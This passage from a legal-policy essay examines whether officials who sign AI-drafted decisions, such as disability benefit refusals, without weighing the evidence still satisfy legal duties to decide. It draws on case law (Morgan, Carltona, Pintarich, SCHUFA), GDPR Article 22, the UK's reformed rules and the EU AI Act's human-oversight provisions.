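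Law often relies on open standards, such as reasonable care, and courts and regulators decide case by case what those standards require. Meaningful human control could work the same way, since it is already clear how to apply it in extreme cases. An official who can't open the file lacks control over the claim on any of these accounts, even if their signature is on the letter. For less extreme cases, a regulator would have to set requirements for each kind of decision, such as how much of the file an official must read before refusing a disability claim.

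## The argument for requiring a human to decide, and the objections

Before a regulator specifies how much of a file an official must read, there has to be a good reason to make the official read it. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Some legal decisions must rest on the judgment of a designated person.
2. When that person surrenders to an AI system, the judgment is missing, whoever signs.
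3. This is a loss even when the AI's output is correct.
4. Individuals and employers will not prevent surrender unaided.
5. Regulation can reduce surrender at an acceptable cost.

Someone could agree that claimants lose something when officials surrender but still oppose a rule against surrender, because the rule would slow every claim or because officials would ignore it. The argument's premises also hold only for some kinds of decision.

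### A duty to decide in person

The best-known American statement of this duty comes from a dispute over stockyard fees. In 1933, the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling animals. A statute allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. Another official had heard the agents' oral argument but took no responsibility for the order.

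In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that livestock market agents must have a chance to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence himself, and that the order could not stand if they proved it. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes, who described the duty as personal and "akin to that of a judge". The Secretary had declared in the order that he had carefully considered the entire record. Hughes refused to treat this as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute just by saying they had complied.

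Hughes also rejected the idea that a court only needs to check whether the evidence supports the result. Courts defer to an agency's findings of fact because they assume the officer who made them weighed the evidence. If no officer did, the findings don't warrant that deference, however plausible they look. The same reasoning would apply to an AI-drafted refusal that happens to be right.

Under the ruling, assistants may take, sift and analyse evidence, and the officer may read the arguments instead of listening to them. But the officer must then appraise the evidence that justifies the decision. In the disability claim, an official could use the AI system's two-page summary as a guide to the file, but could not rely on the draft refusal instead of weighing the evidence. The Court did not specify how much of the original evidence the officer must see. It also distinguished trial-like proceedings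 of this kind from ordinary executive action, so the duty does not cover everything a public body does.

English law is less strict about who decides. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the wartime government had requisitioned a food factory, and its owners complained that the responsible minister had never considered the matter, which a senior civil servant had decided. The Court of Appeal replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

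The Carltona principle moves the judgment from one person to another, and in the factory case a civil servant did consider whether to take the building. An agency might argue that software can stand in for the minister in the same way, but the court's reasoning does not cover a decision that no person considered. *Morgan* leaves similar room for delegation, since Hughes noted that the case would have been different if the official who heard the argument had also made the order. In both countries, then, the person a statute names can often pass the decision to someone else, who must then make it.

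### Whether a decision needs a mental process

An Australian tax case raised the more basic question of whether there is a decision at all if nobody has thought about the matter. In 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that the official did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a figure that supposedly included the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later maintained that it had never decided to waive the interest, and agreed to waive only a small part of it.

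In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two still ruled for the tax office. They held that there had been no decision about the interest because no official had gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion on it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. Campbell's *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success.

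Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. One Australian statute, on the registration of business names, expressly lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. The agency could not disown that letter by saying the official had meant something else.

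The majority's ruling freed the agency from its own letter and left the citizen with the bill, even though it seems to support requiring human judgment. By the same reasoning, a claimant might lose a benefit because the official who granted it had not thought about the case. Kerr's approach avoids this by separating whether a decision exists from whether the official reached it properly. People can then rely on a decision that is still open to challenge. A law against cognitive surrender should likewise let the person affected object that nobody considered the case, without letting the agency use its own failure as an excuse.

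*Pintarich* also doesn't settle whether cognitive surrender produces a valid decision. The tax official had meant to postpone the question of interest, so the letter contradicted his intention. An official who signs an AI-drafted refusal without reading the file at least intends to refuse the claim. The trial judge had asked for "consideration and evaluation of relevant facts", though, and an intention to refuse would not meet that test on its own.

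### The law-clerk objection

An obvious objection to requiring personal judgment is that judges have long relied on other people's work. Congress began paying for law clerks at the Supreme Court in 1886, and clerks gradually moved from taking dictation to researching and drafting. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, suggests that AI could be seen as the next step. A California appeal court in Riverside sends the parties a tentative opinion before they argue the case. Ehrlich, who has argued there, has heard the judges discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had helped write it.

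This is a good objection to the view that judges must research and write everything themselves, but a much weaker argument that they needn't decide. In Riverside, lawyers on both sides can challenge the draft, and the judges then have to adopt, change or reject it. Even if some judges sign their clerks' drafts unread, that doesn't make the practice lawful.

The duty is therefore narrower than the phrase "a human must decide" suggests. Where a statute calls for someone to weigh evidence, a person must do so, but that person can get help and often doesn't have to be the office-holder the statute names. Legislatures can also remove the duty, as Australia's did for business names.

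### A duty that is hard to enforce

An official's signature is no substitute for forming a judgment about the claimant. The more serious problem is that it is hard to prove the official never formed one, and the stockyard dispute shows why.

After the 1936 ruling, the dispute went back to the lower court. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order for lack of a full hearing, and the Secretary then set rates again for the disputed years. This time the lower court allowed the agents' lawyers to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that administrators deserved the same respect. The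 Court assumed that both were people "of conscience and intellectual discipline".

Together, the rulings of 1936 and 1941 require the person who decides to consider the evidence but largely prevent anyone from asking whether that person did. In 1971, the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, but someone whose claim an official refused after a glance at an AI draft will rarely have that kind of evidence. The stockyard agents at least knew that one official had heard their argument and another had signed the order, while the disability claimant has only a signed letter with sensible reasons in it.

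There are good reasons for the bar. The government warned in 1936 that agencies might be paralysed if anyone who lost could accuse an official of not thinking hard enough and make the official testify. If even a small share of the people who lose disability claims did this, officials would have little time left to decide claims.

However, AI weakens an assumption behind the bar. In 1941, detailed findings were some evidence that a person had worked through the record, because writing them took effort. A language model can now produce equally detailed findings in seconds.

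Software may also provide evidence that nobody had in 1941, since a case-management system can record whether an official opened the file, which pages they viewed and for how long. A court could look at these records without asking officials about their thoughts, though the 1941 ruling does not settle whether a court may demand the records. They would expose the worst cases, in which an official never opened the file and so cannot have weighed its contents, but they could not show that an official who did open it formed a judgment.

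The objection therefore does not refute the premise, but it does mean that lawsuits can achieve less. If claimants can rarely prove cognitive surrender afterwards, a legislature that wants to prevent it has to regulate how officials work before they sign.

### What the claimant loses when the answer is right

It isn't obvious what the warehouse worker has lost if the official signed a legally correct refusal of her claim without thinking. She might have done worse with an official who thought hard and got the law wrong.

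Posner and Saran's comparisons with judges strengthen this objection. In their car-crash case, GPT-5 applied the law far more consistently than federal judges did. In an earlier comparison, *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas federal judges had been swayed more by sympathy than by precedent. Two people with the same injury have a strong interest in getting the same answer, and on this evidence a model may serve that interest better than a judge.

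A claimant could therefore reasonably prefer a machine that decides correctly. Several other interests might still justify a human decision, some much more strongly than others.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) imagine the government billing a taxpayer $100,000 because an AI system found the debt, though nobody knows exactly how. They argue that such a decision is illegitimate because no one can explain it, and unpredictable because no one can tell whether a similar person would get the same bill. Their example fits an opaque scoring system better than a language model, which can write a full explanation.

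But a good explanation may not be the true one. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that US agencies must give the actual reasons for their actions and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. An official who signs a draft refusal without thinking is actually refusing because the system proposed it. The medical reasons in the letter are then not the official's own, which is a real loss. The loss is probably modest when the letter is accurate, because those reasons may be sound and may be all the claimant needs to understand the refusal and appeal.

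**Accountability.** People want someone to answer for a decision, and an official who never considered the claim can't explain the outcome. But the head of the agency could answer for the whole system, as a minister answers to Parliament for thousands of decisions made by others. Theories of control similarly require someone who understands the system and can change it, not a fresh judgment in every case. Accountability is therefore a clearer reason to put a competent person in charge of the software than to have a person decide each claim.

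A claimant doesn't know that a refusal is correct until someone has tested it. Hartzog and Silbey object that AI systems remove points at which people can reflect on a decision and dispute it. An appeal is worth much less if the person hearing it adopts the answer of the system that produced the refusal.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose officials working without AI wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, and a tribunal that examines the claims afresh wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones that reach it. If every refused claimant appeals, only 1% of valid claims fail in the end. Now suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims, and the officials and the tribunal both adopt its answers. The tribunal then repeats every mistake, so 5% of valid claims fail, five times as many as without AI, even though the AI makes half as many errors as the officials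 did.

With these figures, the human arrangement does better only if more than about 56% of wrongly refused claimants appeal. If nobody appealed, the AI system would halve the number of errors. Human errors are also not fully independent, because a confusing file can mislead everyone who reads it. In this example, the best arrangement is for the AI system to decide first and an independent tribunal to hear every appeal, so that only 0.5% of valid claims fail. The ability to contest a decision is therefore a strong reason to require human judgment on appeal, but a weaker reason to require it in every first decision.

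A single AI system may make the same mistake about everyone with a particular condition, whereas a hundred officials would make different mistakes. A correct answer in one claim doesn't remove this danger, because officials who adopt all of the system's answers will adopt the wrong ones too. If officials decided independently, some of the claims the system gets wrong would succeed, and the different outcomes might alert someone to the problem. However, an agency can correct a system once for everybody, whereas it can't change a hundred officials' habits all at once. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has identified the problem. This is an advantage only if somebody is looking for mistakes, and uniformity is a serious risk otherwise.

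Judges sometimes change the law while applying it, by finding an ambiguity in a harsh statute or deciding that an old precedent doesn't fit new facts. Ehrlich lists six things people want from a judge and rates AI well on five: accuracy, fidelity to the law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline and productivity. He thinks it lacks the sixth, conscience, by which he means the ability to recognise when a technically correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. Hartzog and Silbey similarly fear that AI systems will lock in legal categories that people now adapt through argument.

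Formalists, who want judges to apply rules as written, would welcome some of this, since they think legislatures should repair bad law. A model can also propose a new reading of a statute if asked, but it lacks the authority to choose that reading for everyone else. A judge who adopts its proposal without thinking has not really exercised that authority either. This matters greatly in a supreme court and very little in most benefit claims, which set no precedent. But unfamiliar problems often appear first in ordinary cases, and someone has to notice them.

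A correct output can still fail to satisfy these interests, but that doesn't mean they always outweigh accuracy. If an attentive official would get many more claims wrong than the AI, it would be hard to justify those errors to the people wrongly refused by saying that a human had judged their claims.

### Whether offices will prevent surrender themselves

An official who signs a draft without reading the file saves an hour, and the official's manager sees a shorter queue, but the claimant is harmed if the draft is wrong. Cognitive surrender can therefore spread even if officials and managers are neither lazy nor dishonest.

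Ehrlich notices the same problem in courts, where heavy caseloads make AI attractive, but a judge who is too busy to write a draft is probably also too busy to check one carefully. Hartzog and Silbey expect financial pressure to push institutions to replace people once AI looks "good enough". Wanting to get the answer right may not be enough either. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them about their mistakes, the participants still followed most of the wrong AI answers they consulted.

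Officials can quickly come to rely on a confident AI output, as an example from the US government shows. *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used a language model to find veterans' health contracts that did not directly support patient care. The staff treated the contracts it identified as candidates for cancellation, although some apparently provided critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

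The best reply is that many decision-makers already have strong reasons to think for themselves. A lawyer who files invented cases risks a penalty and a ruined reputation, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to look for such cases. The bail judges in Wisconsin and Utah often disagreed with the recommendations they saw, even without a rule against surrender. Employers may also worry about being sued.

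These incentives work where someone can spot the mistake and wants to expose it. That is usually true in a lawsuit between two companies, but often not in a benefits office, where the claimant may have no lawyer and may never learn that the summary left out her specialist's letter. The premise is therefore much more convincing for mass decisions about individuals than for contested litigation.

### The claim that AI erodes institutions

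Hartzog and Silbey make a far broader argument for outside intervention. They think AI systems damage civic institutions, including courts and public agencies, even when people use the systems as intended, and they identify three ways in which this happens:

- People hand over skilled work, lose practice at it and stop passing their knowledge on to colleagues.
- Automation removes moments at which people would have reflected or disagreed, and it hides moral choices inside the system.
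- People deal with machines instead of each other, which weakens their shared sense of purpose.

They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They credit the law professor Ari Waldman with a subtler version of the second point, that AI may move judgment to other people more than it removes it. Decisions that benefits officials used to make in each case would pass to the system's designers, whose expertise is in software.

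In a reply summarized in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the legal scholar Andrew Perlman questions what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. He argues that courts and agencies should be transparent and deliberative but are often slow, opaque or closed to people without money, and that AI might reduce some of those faults. He makes no prediction and thinks any confident forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, is too simple.

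Perlman's criticism is fair, and it undermines Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence" claim. They describe plausible mechanisms but do not measure how much damage these do to courts or agencies, or weigh that damage against the benefits. In Pakistan, courts whose judges received an AI tool and training appear to have resolved more cases without a rise in appeals. This is evidence against inevitable decline, although one year is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

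Their point about expertise still supports regulation, even if the rest of the argument is too sweeping. Each official may sensibly accept a draft to save time, but if all of them do so for years, the agency may have nobody left who can tell when the system is wrong. No single official has much reason to prevent that, and a manager judged on this year's backlog may not either.

### The cost of making people decide

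Delay is also an injustice. A disabled person may lose her home while waiting a year for a correct decision. A rule that makes officials read more will lengthen the queue unless the agency hires more officials. Spending another half hour on each of the 2.3 million disability claims that the US Social Security Administration processed in fiscal 2025 would take 1.15 million hours, roughly a year's work for 640 full-time employees.

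The stockyard litigation shows how much delay procedural requirements can cause. The Secretary opened the inquiry in 1930, and the Supreme Court did not finish with it until 1941. The lower court held more than half a million dollars in disputed fees for years. After all the argument about whether the Secretary had properly considered the evidence, the Court upheld rates at the same level as those in the original order.

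Coglianese adds a legal objection to requiring human judgment everywhere. US courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance when the agency ignored an important part of the problem. He argues that an agency may rely on an AI tool it has tested and found reliable, and that it would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use one that is demonstrably better than people. This second claim is a prediction about how courts would rule, and he may underestimate statutes that require an officer to weigh the evidence. But he rightly puts the burden of justification on anyone who would accept more wrong decisions to keep a person involved.

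However, testing is possible only for some decisions. An agency can compare a system's answers on thousands of similar claims with careful human decisions, but it can't do this for a one-off policy choice. Coglianese gives the example of the US limit on ozone in the air. When he asked ChatGPT, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. There is only one national standard, so nobody can work out how often the model gets such standards right. The agency would have to study the health evidence and the alternatives itself.

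Caputo's lessons from administrative law suggest how regulators could limit the cost. His subject is whether people should let AI systems help to govern AI, so the lessons apply to individual legal decisions only by analogy. Legislatures already hand power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo draws five lessons from how US law handles this:

- It is possible to give an expert body real power and still oversee it, though one has to be traded off against the other.
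- Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and some matters may be unsuitable for it.
- Procedural duties, such as giving reasons and considering the whole record, can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.
- The people a decision affects should be able to take part, because they often know things the experts don't.
- Relying on someone more competent is not always a mistake.

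These lessons favour selective rules over a general requirement that a person redo everything. For example, an agency could let a system sort documents and grant straightforward claims, and leave contested evidence to officials. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the analogy has a serious weakness. Administrative law can work without expert overseers because a judge still checks whether the agency considered the record and explained its decision. If the official overseeing an AI system accepts its account of the record and its reasons without scrutiny, the official follows the procedure in form only. Some critics argue that oversight rules then do harm by giving false assurance. The burden of a rule is acceptable only if the rule leads to some real judgment.

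### Which decisions the argument covers

The five premises fit some legal tasks much better than others:

| Kind of decision | Does it call for a person's judgment? | What is lost if the output is correct? | Will people prevent surrender unaided? | Is a rule worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, undisputed facts | Rarely | Very little | It hardly matters | No, but someone must monitor the system |
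| Assessing a person's claim | Yes, if the legal test requires evaluation | Some, mainly in refusals | Often not | Probably for refusals, less clearly for grants |
| Appeals and contested trials | Yes | A great deal | Partly, if both sides have lawyers | Yes |
| One-off policy choices | Yes | A great deal, and nobody can easily confirm that it is correct | Partly, because courts demand a record | Yes |
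| A lawyer's advice or filing | Usually | Less, if the client knowingly accepts it | Often, if an opponent checks | Yes for duties to the court, less clearly for private advice |

The argument is strongest for appeals. The person hearing an appeal must act as an independent check, there are fewer appeals than first decisions, and some appeals shape the law for later cases. If an agency can provide careful human judgment at only one stage, the calculation about repeated errors suggests that it should be the appeal stage, as long as claimants can find out what went wrong and appeal without great difficulty.

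The argument fails for the fixed winter payment because the legislature has already made the judgment. Requiring a signature on each payment would cost money and could lead to rubber-stamping.

The disability claim falls between the two. Deciding whether an injury prevents substantial work requires judgment, and the claimant may be unable to spot an omission. A wrong refusal can do grave harm by leaving the claimant without an income, while a wrong grant costs public money. That difference justifies reviewing refusals first when time is scarce, but an official who sees only the claims a system proposes to refuse may come to expect them all to be weak.

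A legislature could avoid the problem by replacing the evaluative test with a fixed one, such as a list of diagnoses that automatically qualify. Software could then apply the law without substituting for anyone's judgment. But two people with the same diagnosis would get the same result even if one can work and the other can't, and the legislature would have to decide openly that speed and consistency justify treating them alike.

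## What the law requires of public bodies that use AI

Legislators who want a person to judge claims like the warehouse worker's have mainly used two techniques. EU data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by automated means, and the UK now has a looser version of that rule. The EU's AI Act sets out what the people overseeing an AI system must be able to do. The restriction on automated decisions works only if someone can tell whether an official made a decision or only signed it. An official who has every ability the AI Act requires may still sign without using any of them.

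### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a disability benefit clearly has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions.

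The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that protects the person's interests. Only the last is much use to a benefits agency, because a benefit isn't a contract and someone who needs the money can hardly refuse consent freely. A decision based on health data, which makes up most of the disability file, also needs either explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

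The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an agency cannot avoid the article just by having an official click to approve a decision. They expect the official to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

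The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

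By the same logic, an AI system's draft refusal of a disability claim could count as the decision if officials nearly always sign what the system drafts. SCHUFA involved two private companies, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body later the same month. Austria's employment service had planned to use software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had accepted that the system fell outside Article 22 because counsellors had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the counsellors' formal final say didn't show how heavily they would rely on the estimate.

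Courts still have to decide what evidence proves strong reliance. The Court of Justice didn't have to decide this because the German court had already found strong reliance as a fact. A high rate of agreement between officials and an AI system is not enough, because an accurate official and an accurate system will usually agree even when the official doesn't rely on the system. Better evidence would show what officials do when the AI's draft is wrong, or whether they look at anything else before they sign.

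A Dutch case illustrates the second kind of evidence. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic, without requiring the drivers to prove what the reviewers had been thinking. The court relied partly on Uber's failure to show what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

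### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of amendments to EU digital law, proposed new wording for it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

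National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have accepted only the second change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still describes a right with exceptions. It adds that a company is not barred from automating a decision that a contract requires just because a human could make it, and that the company should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

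The governments announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and Parliament is expected to adopt one in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies. The change to the contract exception would matter to banks and insurers, but very little to an agency that pays benefits under a statute.

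### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the new Articles 22A to 22D come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy).

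Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Article 22B lists the remaining restrictions, and Article 22C sets out four safeguards for significant automated decisions. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on these points, including on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

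The most detailed account of meaningful human involvement is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance it published on 31 March. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) According to the draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
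- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions will never be checked. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the human reviewer took part.

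Most of these criteria concern an official's position and training, which the agency can arrange in advance. An official who signs an unread draft may meet all of those and still fail the last criterion, which requires attention to the claimant's own data and is the hardest to verify afterwards. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager warns an employee about lateness "following a review" of clocking-in data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but does not explain how the manager would show that the review was more than a glance.

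The draft sensibly limits what counts as a decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and its software merely applies the rule. On this reading, the fixed winter payment to everyone over 70 might fall outside the automated-decision rules if age and residence are undisputed. By contrast, the ICO's own example of a significant automated decision involves a system that uses profiling to evaluate whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay them.

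Health data is again subject to stricter rules. To automate the disability decision completely, a UK agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 might already be such a law, because it allows a computer for which an official is responsible to make many benefit decisions. An agency relying on it would also have to satisfy a substantial public interest condition and provide all four safeguards.

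The guidance is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft that will inform a later statutory code of practice, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Officials therefore have the regulator's provisional view of the law, which a court need not follow. The matter has some urgency because the impact assessment published with the draft (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

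### German laws that allow full automation

Germany is more permissive. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a public authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion means a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the removal of an illegal building. A margin of judgment is rarer and covers assessments that courts leave largely to the authority, such as marking a state examination.

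Under these conditions, a legislature could still permit a machine to apply a test that takes some evaluation, provided that courts can fully review the result. This is because German courts usually decide for themselves whether an authority applied a vague statutory term correctly, so the term does not give the authority a margin of judgment.

The disability claim would fall under Germany's Social Code rather than section 35a, because it concerns benefits. The parallel provision, section 31a of Book X, allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider significant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated procedure would miss.

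The advantage of this arrangement over requiring a signature on everything is that the legislature decides openly which decisions need no official, so the agency has no reason to pretend to review them. But somebody has to identify the unusual cases. A file with something like the specialist's letter in it should go to an official, and a system that misses the letter when summarising the file will probably also miss it when sorting the claims.

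### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, classes some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also includes some uses by courts.

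Article 14 sets the rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. It is addressed mainly to the provider, the company or body that develops the system. The benefits agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The table lists each clause and what it could mean for the disability claim.

| Clause | Requirement | Possible meaning for the disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design, including the interface, lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The official can go from any statement in the draft to the page behind it |
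| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | The provider plans for officials who sign without reading |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out | The software lists documents that the summary left out, or the instructions tell officials to look for them |
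| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and detect malfunctions | The official knows that summaries can omit evidence |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs or recommends human decisions | The official gets training or a warning about relying too much on drafts |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The official doesn't mistake fluent reasons for strong evidence |
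| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | The official can reject the draft and write a different decision |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Staff can halt the drafting if the system starts misreading files |
| 14(5) | At least two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions | Does not apply |

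Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't require overseers to do any of them in a particular case. If an official understood the system, knew about automation bias and had full power to reject drafts, but signed every one unread, the system would still comply with Article 14. Only the clause on biometric identification requires humans to confirm the output before anyone acts on it.

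Statutes rarely name a psychological tendency, and providers can at least learn from the reference to automation bias that a capable overseer may still rely too much on the system. But awareness is a weak remedy. The recruiters and bankers whom researchers warned about a discriminatory AI system followed it about as often as others followed a fair one. The clause also concerns reliance on output, so a provider could comply by warning about wrong recommendations without mentioning documents missing from a summary.

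This approach is defensible because a regulator can inspect an interface, a training course or a reject button before anyone gets hurt, but can't inspect what an official is thinking. An official who can't open the original file has no real chance to form a judgment, so the abilities listed in Article 14 are worth securing even though they aren't sufficient. The problem arises if an agency treats having those abilities as proof that its officials make the decisions.

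### What the agency itself must do

Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must monitor how the system performs and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where it controls them. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them.

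Article 26 requires the people who oversee an AI system to have the necessary "support". A regulator could argue that an official with two minutes for a 300-page file lacks that support, because they have no time to check the draft. An agency might reply that Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources. No court or regulator has settled the point, and the Act sets no minimum reading time or limit on the number of files per official.

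Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and describe how people will oversee it. Managers with an unrealistic oversight plan could therefore have to put it in writing before they adopt the system, which would let critics compare the plan with what happens in practice.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate requirement in Article 26 to choose competent and trained overseers remains, but it does not apply yet.

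### When the duties apply, and to which tools

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, the sections containing Articles 14, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that legislators should have changed its substance. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks every change legislators made.

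Many benefits agencies will have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The grace period also covers copies of the same type and model sold later. An agency could therefore install a system in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply, if the provider launched the same design before December 2027 and has not significantly changed it. It is unclear how this will work for products whose underlying language model changes every few months.

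A provider may also argue that its tool is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a task preparatory to someone's assessment. The provider of the tool that writes the two-page summary could describe it as preparatory, but the provider of the tool that drafts the refusal would have a much weaker case, because the draft proposes the outcome. The exemption never covers profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics such as health or performance at work. A tool whose summary assesses how far the claimant's injury limits her would therefore probably not qualify.

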